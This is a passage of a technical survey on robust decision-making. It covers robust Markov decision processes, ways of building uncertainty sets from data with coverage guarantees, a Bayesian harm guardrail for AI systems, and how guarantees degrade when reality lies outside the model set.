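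P(s′ | s, a) = u₁(s, a) w₁(s′) + … + uᵣ(s, a) wᵣ(s′).

The weights u₁, …, uᵣ are known and sum to 1 for each state and action. The factors w₁, …, wᵣ are uncertain, and many states may share them. If each factor can vary independently of the others, a version of robust value iteration finds the best policy efficiently, and that policy takes a fixed action in each state.

Grand-Clément's 2026 notes show that, if rewards do not depend on the next state, these links make no difference to the worst case of a policy without memory. Its worst case over the factor set is the same as over the smallest (s,a)-rectangular set that contains it. Nature makes each factor as bad as possible by moving its probability towards next states with low values. Since the weights are never negative, a factor that is worst for one state is worst for every state that uses it, so the links never force nature to trade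 off one state against another.

A factor model of this type therefore cannot represent the two steps that succeed with probabilities p and 1 − p. It can still give a better guarantee than some other rectangular set, but only because it allows different probabilities in individual states.

The links do matter if rewards depend on the next state, but the problem is then much harder. Grand-Clément proves that computing the worst case of one fixed policy is NP-hard even with a single factor. Memory may also help. In a two-state example with a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy without memory guarantees −3.33, while a policy that uses memory of an early transition guarantees −2.66.

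Another option is to drop rectangularity and list a finite number of models. Evaluating a policy in each model then gives its worst case. But Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* that finding even a nearly optimal policy can be NP-hard. Earlier papers had claimed that a method of repeated small improvements would always get close to the best policy in a polynomial number of steps. Kitamura and colleagues give a counterexample with three states, two actions and two models.

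In that example, always taking the first action has a worst-case cost of 0.1, and always taking the second has a worst-case cost of 0.505. Small changes to the second policy only raise its worst-case cost, so the method gets stuck there. The policy's guarantee is still valid, but its worst-case cost is about five times as high as it needs to be. An accurate model set can thus lead to a worse policy than a cruder set would if the search fails to find the better policy.

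### Budgets of uncertainty

Rectangular sets allow every probability to take its worst value at once, whereas a budget of uncertainty limits how much can go wrong in total. *The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2001) proposed such a budget for linear optimisation so that a planner can adjust how cautious a solution is.

For example, suppose a project consists of 100 consecutive tasks, each taking 10 minutes give or take 1 minute. The nominal total is 1,000 minutes and the worst case is 1,100. With a budget of Γ, the planner prepares for at most Γ tasks taking the full extra minute by allowing 1,000 + Γ minutes. If the errors are independent and symmetric around zero, the probability of running late is at most exp(−Γ²/200) by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for sums of independent quantities.

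| Budget Γ | Minutes allowed | Probability of running late |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | At most 50% |
| 20 | 1,020 | At most 13.5% |
| 30 | 1,030 | At most 1.1% |
| 40 | 1,040 | At most 0.03% |
| 100 | 1,100 | 0 |

An extra 30 minutes gives almost 99% confidence, while certainty takes an extra 100 minutes. The saving is proportionally larger with more tasks, because the budget needed for a given probability grows only with the square root of the number of tasks. To keep the risk below 1% by this formula, the planner needs 9.6 of the 10 possible extra minutes for 10 tasks, but only about 303 of the 10,000 possible extra minutes for 10,000 tasks.

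In exchange, the planner has to accept a probabilistic guarantee instead of an absolute one and assume that the errors are independent. If a single cause made all 100 tasks a minute longer or a minute shorter with equal probability, the project would run late half the time under any budget below 100. A budget is therefore risky when one hidden fault can affect everything at once.

A budget can also limit deviations in a decision process. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, describe a model called "lightning does not strike twice", in which the transition probabilities may differ from their nominal values only a limited number of times. Suppose each of ten steps succeeds with a nominal probability of 0.98, which may fall to 0.90. The probability that all ten succeed is 0.82 in the nominal model and 0.35 if every step is at its worst. If at most two steps can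 deviate, the guaranteed probability is 0.69.

When there are decisions to make, the usual algorithm makes a separate copy of each state for each possible number of deviations so far, so the decision maker must know how many have occurred. Grand-Clément questions how anyone could know this, since a decision maker normally sees only the next state, not the probabilities that produced it. Ou and Bi report that the problem is NP-hard in general without this information.

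A budget can also cover several actions in the same state. Suppose two procedures each have a nominal success probability of 0.8, and their shortfalls can add up to at most 0.2. If both probabilities could fall by 0.2, the best guarantee would be 0.6. With the shared budget, choosing between the procedures with a fair coin guarantees 0.7, because the shortfalls can't depend on how the coin lands.

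*Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) gives fast algorithms for sets with such budgets. Solving a robust problem with them often takes only a logarithmic factor longer than solving an ordinary decision process. As with other s-rectangular sets, the best policy may have to randomise, which can be hard to justify in fields such as medicine.

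### Minimax regret

A worst-case rule can give too much weight to a model in which every policy does badly. Minimax regret addresses this by comparing each policy with the best one for the same model. The difference between their results is the policy's regret in that model, and minimax regret picks the policy whose largest regret across the models is smallest.

| | Success in a harsh model | Success in a mild model | Worst case | Largest regret |
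|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan C | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Plan D | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Maximin picks plan C because it succeeds two percentage points more often than plan D in the harsh model. Minimax regret picks plan D, whose regret is never more than 0.02. But low regret doesn't ensure a good result, and plan D still fails 92% of the time in the harsh model. If the specification sets an absolute floor of 0.10 on the probability of success, only plan C passes.

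The choice can also depend on options that nobody would take. Suppose we add a plan E that succeeds with probability 0.60 in the harsh model and never in the mild one. Its largest regret is 0.95, so it is not chosen under the rule. But adding it raises the largest regret of plan C to 0.50 and that of plan D to 0.52, so the rule now ranks C above D.

A related approach measures improvement over a policy already in use. Ou and Bi describe the problem of finding

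max over π of min over M in 𝓜 of [R(π, M) − R(π₀, M)],

where π₀ is the existing policy. Keeping π₀ scores exactly 0 in every model, so there is always an acceptable choice and no need to refuse to act. But the guarantee is only as good as π₀. If the existing policy causes accidents, the new one may cause just as many.

Finding the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over an old policy is NP-hard even for (s,a)-rectangular sets, where a maximin policy is easy to compute. Both policies are evaluated on the same model, so the worst case is the model that most reduces the new policy's return relative to the old one's. You can't find that model by choosing the worst transition probabilities for each state separately.

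### Measured trade-offs

Goyal and Grand-Clément measured both nominal and worst-case performance in two small problems, deciding when to repair a deteriorating machine and choosing a patient's drug dose at each stage of an illness. They compared a factor set with an s-rectangular set, and scaled the results so that the best policy for the nominal model scores 100 in that model. The margin is the largest permitted error in a single probability.

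| Problem and model set | Margin | Nominal policy, worst case | Robust policy, nominal model | Robust policy, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, s-rectangular | 0.05 | 91.74 | 99.28 | 91.90 |
| Machine, s-rectangular | 0.09 | 85.46 | 97.81 | 86.62 |
| Machine, factor | 0.09 | 90.04 | 100.00 | 90.04 |
| Patient, s-rectangular | 0.05 | 45.75 | 91.48 | 52.09 |
| Patient, s-rectangular | 0.09 | 31.51 | 89.56 | 38.69 |
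| Patient, factor | 0.09 | 35.63 | 92.92 | 36.56 |

Robust policies often lost more performance in the nominal model than they gained in the worst case. With the s-rectangular set and a margin of 0.09, the robust policy for the machine lost 2.2 points in the nominal model and gained 1.2 in the worst case, while the one for the patient lost 10.4 and gained 7.2. With the patient's factor set, the robust policy lost 7.1 and gained only 0.9. With the machine's factor set, the nominal policy was already the best robust policy, so robustness didn't reduce nominal performance.

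The patient's results also show that a better policy sometimes helps only a little. Errors of at most 0.05 cut the nominal policy's score from 100 to 46, and the best robust policy raised it only to 52. More accurate estimates would have helped far more than a more cautious policy.

Goyal and Grand-Clément conclude that factor sets are less conservative, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of linking the states, because the factor set is not a subset of the s-rectangular set. For the patient with a margin of 0.09, the best guarantee is 36.56 over the factor set and 38.69 over the s-rectangular set, and a subset could not have a lower best guarantee.

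Both robust policies were also tested on 10,000 random models near the nominal one. With a margin of 0.09 and independent errors, the factor policy averaged 97.6 for the machine and 73.8 for the patient, while the s-rectangular policy averaged 95.8 and 64.9. These averages measure performance under random errors, not worst-case performance.

In some newer experiments, robustness gave up much less performance. *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) compared nominal and robust controllers on randomly generated control problems, with sets of noise distributions of increasing size. As the sets grew, the robust controllers had far lower worst-case costs than the nominal ones, but their costs under the nominal distribution were not much higher. The problems had only two dimensions and two time steps, so they may not be typical of longer tasks.

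*Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) compares nominal controllers, which are planned without robustness, with the best possible controllers in three small models. The nominal controllers' worst-case average rewards per step were −2, −1 and 0.1, while the best possible were 0, −0.075 and 0.4. More computation didn't help the nominal method, because it was optimizing nominal reward rather than worst-case reward.

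In these examples, the robust policy gives up between nothing and about a tenth of nominal performance. The loss depends on whether some other policy is almost as good in the nominal model and much less sensitive to errors, as well as on the size of the set.

### When is a set too large to be useful?

*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) recommends computing how nominal performance and robustness change together, then choosing the size of the set from the resulting curve. It argues that worst-case optimisation is not inherently conservative, because it can find all the efficient compromises between nominal performance and robustness.

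For the machine with retries, suppose each of the fast operation's three probabilities can differ from its nominal value by up to m. In the worst model, success has probability 0.7 − m and permanent failure 0.1 + m, so the operation eventually succeeds with probability (0.7 − m)/0.8. The slow procedure still succeeds with probability 0.82.

| Margin m | Fast operation, worst case | Best guarantee | Robust choice in the nominal model |
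|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.875 |
| 0.04 | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.875 |
| 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Up to a margin of 0.044, the robust choice is the fast operation, which gives up no performance in the nominal model. Beyond that, the slow procedure has the better guarantee, but choosing it lowers nominal performance by 5.5 percentage points. This loss does not grow with larger margins. An operator who is unsure whether the right margin is 0.06 or 0.10 can therefore safely use 0.10, but the choice between 0.04 and 0.05 deserves careful study.

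The slow procedure limits the loss only because its success probability is known. If every transition probability in a decision process could take any value, nature could always send the agent to the worst state. When rewards depend only on the current state and action, the best guarantee from state s would be

V(s) = (highest immediate reward in s) + γm/(1 − γ),

where m is now the lowest value, over all states, of the highest immediate reward available there. The future term is the same whatever the agent does, so the robust policy simply takes the largest immediate reward.

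In Goyal and Grand-Clément's repair problem, the reward is 20 in the seven states where the machine works, 18 during a normal repair, 10 during a long repair and 0 when the machine has broken down. The discount factor is 0.8, and the process is equally likely to start in any of the ten states. If every model is possible, the worst one moves the machine to the broken state after the first step and keeps it there. Every policy then has the same guarantee, 16.8, so the guarantee is no help in choosing between repairing the machine and leaving it alone.

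Now suppose the operator knows only that ordering a repair always leads to the normal repair state. Ordering a repair at every step then earns 18 per step after the first, which raises the guarantee from 16.8 to 88.8. A set of models can therefore leave almost every transition unconstrained and still give a useful guarantee, provided it rules out the outcomes that would make one particular workable policy fail.

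## How is a model set built from data, and how likely is it to contain the truth?

Models are usually excluded from the set on the basis of observations, which can be misleading by chance. For example, a coin that lands heads 60% of the time will show more tails than heads in about one in six series of ten tosses. So nobody can be certain that a set built from data contains the true model, but statistical methods can give a lower limit on the probability that it does, which is called the set's coverage.

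### From coverage to a guarantee

Suppose that a procedure turns data into a model set 𝓜, and that 𝓜 contains the true environment M* with probability at least 1 − δ. Let V(π) be the robust value of a policy π over 𝓜. If M* is in 𝓜, then

V(π) = min of R(π, M) over all M in 𝓜 ≤ R(π, M*),

because the lowest value in a set cannot be higher than the value of any one member. The policy therefore achieves at least V(π) in reality whenever the set contains the truth, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, give this proof for decision processes.

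When 𝓜 contains M*, the inequality holds for every policy at once, so an operator can use the same data to build the set and to choose the policy. This limits the harm from the optimizer's curse, because even a policy whose high score comes from estimation errors achieves at least its robust value.

The probability 1 − δ describes the procedure for building sets, not any particular set. If 1,000 operators each collect their own data and build a set with δ = 0.01, on average at most 10 of the sets will exclude the true model, and an operator usually can't tell from the set whether theirs does. A policy's guarantee may still hold when the set excludes the true model, because that model may happen to suit the policy.

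### An interval for each probability

The most common construction for a process with unknown transition probabilities works as follows:

1. For each state and action, count how often the action was taken there (n) and how often each next state followed (k).
2. Estimate each transition probability as k/n.
3. Choose a total error probability δ and divide it by the number of unknown probabilities, m.
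4. Around each estimate, place a confidence interval that misses the true value with probability at most δ/m.
5. Let the model set contain every model whose probabilities all lie in their intervals.

The result is an interval Markov decision process, which robust value iteration can solve. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of the m intervals misses its true value is at most the sum of their error probabilities, m × δ/m = δ. The set therefore contains the true model with probability at least 1 − δ. The union bound doesn't require the errors to be independent, and here they aren't, because the probabilities of an action's next states add up to 1. If one estimate is too high, another must be too low.

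Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple interval with half-width

h = √(ln(2m/δ) / (2n)).

With 50 unknown probabilities, 1,000 samples for each and a total error probability of 0.01, each interval is allowed a 0.0002 chance of missing the true value. Its half-width is then h = √(9.21/2,000), or about 0.068, so an estimate of 0.30 becomes an interval from 0.232 to 0.368. With 100,000 samples for each probability, h falls to about 0.0068, so an interval one-tenth as wide takes a hundred times as much data.

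Raising the confidence takes much less extra data. With 1,000 samples for each probability, covering 50,000 probabilities instead of 50 widens h only from 0.068 to 0.090. Cutting δ from 0.01 to one in a million, with 50 probabilities, widens it from 0.068 to 0.096. Step 3 is still necessary, because if 50 independent intervals each fail with probability 0.01, there is a 39% chance that at least one fails.

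The width of the intervals for a state and action depends on the number of samples for that pair, not on the size of the whole data set. If nobody has tried an action in some state, its intervals there run from 0 to 1. For example, a long record of careful driving may contain almost no information about how the car behaves in a skid.

### Tighter intervals

Hoeffding's interval has the same width whatever the estimate, although estimates near 0 or 1 vary less than estimates near 0.5. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) recommend two replacements in *What Are the Odds?*. The Clopper–Pearson interval excludes any probability under which a count at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, would be too unlikely. The Wilson score interval with continuity correction starts from a normal approximation and widens it slightly to ensure coverage.

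Suppose an action led to a crash in 20 of 1,000 trials, and the interval for the crash probability may miss the true value with probability at most 0.0002. Hoeffding's interval runs from 0 to 0.088, while the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from about 0.007 to 0.042. The upper limit usually determines a safety guarantee, and the Clopper–Pearson limit is less than half of Hoeffding's. At an estimate of 0.5, the improvement is smaller, with a half-width of about 0.059 for Clopper–Pearson and 0.068 for Hoeffding.

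Some popular intervals contain the true value less often than their stated confidence level. Meggendorfer and colleagues reject the textbook Wald interval and the uncorrected Wilson interval for this reason. If a crash has a probability of 0.001, there is a 37% chance of seeing no crash in 1,000 trials. The Wald interval then contains only zero, which would rule out crashes entirely. The Clopper–Pearson interval still allows a crash probability of up to 0.009.

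Knowledge of the process can also reduce the amount of data needed. If an action has only two possible next states, one interval is enough, because the two probabilities sum to one. If the agent can move among a group of states for as long as it likes, the exact probabilities inside the group don't affect its best chance of eventually reaching a goal. Meggendorfer and colleagues combined such savings with better intervals and needed up to 100 times fewer samples.

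### Checking the data more than once

These intervals are valid for a sample size fixed in advance. But people often collect some data, compute the guarantee and, if it is too weak, collect more. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, show that this can make the intervals lose their stated coverage. Each new look at the data is another chance for the interval to miss the truth, and the decision to stop depends on the data.

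If someone recomputes the interval after every sample and uses the full error allowance each time, then for some transition probabilities it is certain to exclude the true value eventually. This has been proved for all the usual intervals. Six of the seven earlier methods examined reused the allowance in this way, which invalidates their proofs of correctness.

One remedy is to divide the allowance between looks, for instance δ/2 for the first, δ/4 for the second and so on. A more efficient remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with probability at least 1 − δ, *all* contain the true value, so an operator can stop sampling at any time. The best sequences add only a term that grows like ln ln n to the formula for the width, and ln ln n is 2.6 after a million samples. With confidence sequences and a more selective way of sampling, Kueffner and colleagues needed on average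 one fiftieth as many samples as the previous best tool.

### Learning shared parameters

Separate intervals ignore any link between probabilities, whereas Schnitzer and colleagues use such links to get more from the same data. In one of their examples, a rover on Mars receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. At each position, the probability that a command arrives is

v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂,

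where the weights v₁ and v₂ are known for each position, and the channel reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂ are unknown but the same everywhere.

The method first learns an interval for each distinct formula, pooling the data from all transitions that share it. An interval from 0.6 to 0.7 at one position becomes a condition on the parameters, 0.6 ≤ v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ ≤ 0.7. The model set contains every model whose parameters meet all these conditions. The true parameters meet them whenever all the intervals are correct, so the set still contains the true model with probability at least 1 − δ.

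In a smaller example, the success probability is θ in one state and 1 − θ in another, and the data give an interval from 0.4 to 0.7 for both. Since 1 − θ is at least 0.4, θ is at most 0.6. Since 1 − θ is at most 0.7, θ is at least 0.3, but the data already put θ at 0.4 or more. Both intervals therefore shrink to 0.4 to 0.6 without any new data.

The resulting set is usually not rectangular, so Schnitzer and colleagues enclose it in larger sets that are easier to handle. Enlarging the set cannot reduce the coverage. The most practical option is to compute the lowest and highest value each formula can take over the permitted parameters. This again gives an interval process, but with narrower intervals.

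They tested the method on six problems in three sizes each, with 100,000 simulated runs per problem and a coverage of at least 99.9%. The table shows the resulting bounds on the performance of the truly best policy for the largest version of four problems. Both columns use the same data, pooled across transitions with identical formulas.

| Problem | Separate intervals | Shared parameters |
|---|---|---|
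| Aircraft (probability) | 0.628 to 0.920 | 0.754 to 0.850 |
| Mars rover (probability) | 0 to 0.877 | 0.599 to 0.635 |
| Betting game (expected reward) | 17.5 to 263 | 56.5 to 65.5 |
| Engagement (expected reward) | 39.1 to 45.4 | 41.3 to 43.8 |

For the rover, separate intervals guaranteed nothing, while the shared parameters guaranteed a success probability of almost 0.6. The computation took only about 6% longer. The method has difficulty with very many distinct formulas, and it ran out of time after two hours on one problem with 185,209 of them.

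The extra precision depends on the formulas being right. If no parameter values satisfy all the conditions, the formulas are probably wrong, because this happens with probability at most δ when they are right.

### Shielding a policy learned from records

In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy from a fixed set of records, without trying actions itself. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) use a model set built from data to keep such a program from taking dangerous actions. They build an interval process with Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound. For each state and action, they then compute the worst-case probability of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state, assuming the best possible behaviour afterwards. A shield removes every action whose worst-case risk is above a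 chosen limit. With probability at least 1 − δ, every action that meets the limit in the model set also meets it in the true process.

This guarantee covers each action separately and assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards, so the total risk over many actions can exceed the risk limit. Suppose one action causes an accident with probability 0.15 and otherwise changes nothing, while another leads safely to the target. With a risk limit of 0.2, the shield allows the first action every time. An agent that takes it ten times has an accident with probability 0.80. Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore past risk to keep the computation manageable.

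They tested the shield with two learning algorithms on four problems, the largest a simplified Pacman game with about 118,000 states. Each experiment ran 1,000 times with δ = 0.1. With small data sets, the shielded algorithms generally did better than the unshielded ones, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. With large data sets, the two usually performed about equally well. In Pacman, though, even the worst 1% of shielded runs beat the average unshielded run for every size of data set. In Frozen Lake, where an agent has to cross slippery ice without falling into a hole, shielded policies learned from few records avoided the holes but didn't reach the goal.

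The theorem probably explains little of the improvement with small data sets. Frozen Lake has up to 768 unknown probabilities, so ten samples of an action give an interval with a half-width of about 0.69, which rules out very little. When no action in a state meets the risk limit, the method allows those that come closest, without any guarantee. In that case, the benefit comes from ranking actions by their worst-case risk, which can be useful even when the computed risks are far too high.

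### Wasserstein balls

Intervals work for a finite list of outcomes, but quantities such as demand or wind speed have infinitely many possible values. A common model set for them is a Wasserstein ball, which contains every distribution that one can get from the observed sample by moving probability an average distance of at most ε. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) proves that, if extreme values are rare enough, one can choose ε so that the ball contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − β. The true expected cost of the chosen decision is then at most the computed worst case, with at least the same probability. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) gives the formula for ε, but its constants depend on how rare extreme values are in the true distribution, which is unknown. With N samples in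 m > 2 dimensions, ε shrinks like N^(−1/m) once N is large enough, so halving it takes 8 times as many samples in three dimensions and 1,024 times as many in ten. *Structured ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (2023) explains that a single ball around the sample cannot in general shrink faster, but a set assembled from separate lower-dimensional parts can. The ball may also be larger than necessary. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) points out that the cost guarantee can hold for a smaller ball that doesn't contain the true distribution.

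### The scenario approach

The scenario approach draws N independent samples of whatever is uncertain, called scenarios, and finds the best decision that meets the requirement in all of them, as *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) describes. It doesn't build a set that covers the truth. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) outlines why the approach works for convex problems. A decision fixed in advance that violates the requirement with probability above ε would pass all N scenarios with probability at most (1 − ε)^N. The actual decision depends on the scenarios, but in a convex problem with d variables, at most d of them determine it. For d = 2 and N = 1,000, any of 499,500 pairs of scenarios could determine the decision. For each pair, a decision with a violation probability above 0.02 would pass the other 998 scenarios with probability at most 0.98⁹⁹⁸, or about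 1.8 × 10⁻⁹. By the union bound, the chosen decision has a violation probability of at most 0.02 with more than 99.9% confidence.

This result holds for any distribution, but the requirement may still fail in up to 2% of new cases. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) warns that this failure rate can be unacceptable in safety-critical applications. Newer versions of the result replace d with the number of scenarios that turn out to determine the decision, which may be much smaller. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) uses this number to bound the risk in some non-convex problems too, and *Scen-Opt* (2026), a software toolbox, computes it for convex problems.

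### Keeping every plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) combines a Bayesian prior with a worst case to give an AI system a guardrail, a check that rejects an action if it is too likely to cause harm. Each hypothesis assigns a probability to every sequence of observations and a probability of harm to every action. After each observation, Bayes' rule updates each hypothesis's posterior probability.

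The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm under any theory it keeps. Suppose four theories have posteriors of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, and the probabilities of harm from some action under them are 0.01, 0.02, 0.50 and 0.90 respectively.

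| Threshold α | Number of theories kept | Bound on the probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 0.90 |

The posterior-weighted average probability of harm is 0.07. With α = 0.1, the supposed worst case is lower than this average, so a high threshold can make the guardrail less cautious than ordinary Bayesian prediction.

The bound is valid if the guardrail keeps the true theory. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it always does, provided that

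α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory).

The proof tracks 1/(posterior of the true theory). If the true theory generates the observations, the expected value of this quantity never rises. A non-negative quantity with this property reaches 1/δ times its starting value with probability at most δ. The posterior of the true theory therefore never falls below δ times its prior, with probability at least 1 − δ. Since the combined posterior of any group of theories is at most 1, a theory whose posterior stays above α always passes the test.

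If the true theory has a prior of one in a million and δ is 0.01, α must be below 10⁻⁸. The guardrail then keeps almost any theory with a posterior above 10⁻⁸, and one such theory is enough to block an action. Evidence can eliminate a false theory, but slowly. If each observation is twice as likely under the true theory, and the two theories start out equally probable, it takes about 27 observations to bring the false one below the threshold. If a false theory differs from the truth only in what would happen after an untried action, no amount of other evidence will eliminate it.

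Nobody knows the prior of the true theory in advance, and one in a million may be far too high. If the prior halves with each additional bit of description, a theory with a prior of one in a million takes only 20 bits to write down, less than three characters of ordinary text. A more complex true theory requires a much smaller α, which makes the bound even more cautious.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that exploded if a reward was too high. There were 1,024 possible reward rules with equal priors, so δ = 0.01 would require α to be below about 10⁻⁵. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which prevented most explosions but also most rewards. It rarely intervened when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. For actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, the estimated risk was usually too low when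 α was large.

If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, a less restrictive result holds. From some point on, the theory with the highest product of posterior and harm probability gives a valid bound, without any threshold. The theorem doesn't determine when that point comes, so an operator cannot know whether it has passed.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a later guardrail, which withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the estimated log-odds of harm too much compared with abstaining. It sets a separate limit for the whole deployment, because small increases in risk can add up.

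### Assumptions behind the probabilities

Building intervals from counts requires knowing the full state, including everything that affects the next transition. Suppose a robot's step succeeds with probability 0.9 on a dry floor and 0.5 on a wet one, but the records leave out whether the floor was wet. If half of 100,000 samples come from each floor, the interval for the success probability runs from about 0.693 to 0.707. It excludes both true values, and more data would only narrow it around 0.7.

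The samples must also come from the same process that the policy will face. Records from an old policy can be valid for a new one, because the transition probabilities are conditional on the action. But if people start walking closer to a robot once it seems more careful, the old counts no longer describe the environment. The Bayesian bound allows the data to change over time, but only in ways that the true theory already describes.

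Finally, the true model must belong to the class from which the set is built. Galesloot and colleagues, like Kueffner and colleagues, assume that they know which transitions are possible. Without that knowledge, or a lower limit on the probability of every possible transition, data cannot rule out a rare one. For example, a disaster with a probability of one in 100,000 per step has about a 90% chance of not occurring in 10,000 steps. Schnitzer and colleagues need their formulas to be correct. Bengio and colleagues need one of their theories to describe the world exactly, an assumption that infra-Bayesianism tries to avoid.

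The error probability δ covers only bad luck in sampling. If there is a 5% chance that one of these assumptions is false, reducing δ from 1% to 0.0001% lowers the upper bound on the total error probability only from 6% to just over 5%.

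## What happens when reality lies outside the set, and can it be noticed in time?

When the real environment lies outside the model set, the proof no longer applies, but the policy doesn't necessarily fail. In some systems, performance falls roughly in proportion to the model error, while in others a small error is enough to cause instability. Data collected during operation can show that the set is wrong, but this helps only if there is still time to act.

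### Adaptive controllers with stability proofs

An adaptive controller adjusts its own gains while it runs, so engineers can use it without knowing the plant's exact coefficients. In the late 1970s, researchers proved that several such controllers were stable. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) showed that these controllers could become unstable if the plant had fast dynamics that the model left out.

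In their main example, the model of the plant is

y′ = −y + 2u,

where y is the output and u is the control signal. The controller sets u = cr − ky, where r is the target, and keeps adjusting c and k to make the output behave like a chosen reference system. If the model were exact, c = 1.5 and k = 1 would achieve this perfectly. The simulated plant has an extra component that acts on slow signals like a delay of 0.13 seconds. It changes the plant's response by about 1% at a frequency of 0.1 radians per second, but by 113% at 16.1.

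The stability proofs assume that the designer knows the plant's relative degree, which is the lowest derivative of the output that the control changes directly. This is the first derivative in the model but the third in the simulated plant. As a result, the model is stable for any fixed k above −0.5, while the simulated plant is stable only up to about 17. A controller with k fixed at 1 would have worked on both, but the adaptive controllers failed because nothing stopped their gains from growing.

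| Target r | Disturbance in the measured output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | None | No instability observed |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | Output seems to settle, then becomes unstable |
| 0 | 3 | Output settles for a long time, then becomes unstable |

At 16.1 radians per second, the response lags by half a cycle, so the feedback reinforces an oscillation it should oppose. The last three cases also break the assumption that there are no disturbances.

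In the last case, while k changes slowly, the measured output, which is also the error, is 3/(1 + 2k), and the controller raises k at a rate equal to the square of this error. By this calculation, k takes about 800 seconds to climb from its initial 0.65 to 17. Meanwhile, the measured error shrinks from 1.3 to less than 0.1, so the controller seems to be improving until shortly before it fails. A smaller disturbance only delays the failure. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output, so halving that disturbance quadruples the time to failure.

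The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) describes the problem as a plant that is not in the model set. Later designs enlarge the set. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) proves that all signals stay bounded for a class of plants that includes this example, if a projection algorithm keeps the adjusted gains within fixed limits. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability for a broad class of nonlinear plants as long as the unmodelled part stays below a threshold. Making a neural network model larger may reduce the unmodelled part, but it can also lower the threshold, so a more accurate model may not bring the designer closer to a proof.

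### How fast does a guarantee weaken?

A general answer exists for decision processes with discounting. Suppose every transition distribution in reality is within ε of the corresponding one in some model from the set. Distance here means total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the value of any state lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor.

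Let d be the largest difference, over all states, between a policy's value in the model and its value in reality. The two environments may lead to different next states, which changes the expected future value by at most γε/(1 − γ). The same next state may also have a different value in each environment, which adds at most γd. Therefore

d ≤ γε/(1 − γ) + γd, which gives d ≤ γε/(1 − γ)².

This result is a form of the simulation lemma. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.9 out of a possible 10 when γ = 0.9. When γ = 0.99, it is 99 out of a possible 100, which is practically no guarantee.

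The second figure is too pessimistic. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual proof adds a new error of ε at every step, as if a model could eventually misplace more than all of the probability. They instead track how much the two distributions over states still overlap, which is at least (1 − ε)ᵗ after t steps. If the rewards are the same in both environments, this gives

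d ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

| Discount factor | Highest possible value | Standard bound for ε = 0.01 | Tight bound for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

No better bound is possible in general. In the worst case, the model has a state that earns 1 per step forever, but in reality each step from that state has probability ε of leading to one that earns nothing. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, a policy that guarantees 60 out of 100 across the set guarantees only about 10 if reality lies just outside it. An agent with a long horizon therefore needs a very accurate set or a large margin.

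The bound requires every transition distribution to be nearly right. If a model of a car is accurate on dry roads but badly wrong on ice, ε is large, and the bound is useless unless one can also limit how often the car drives on ice.

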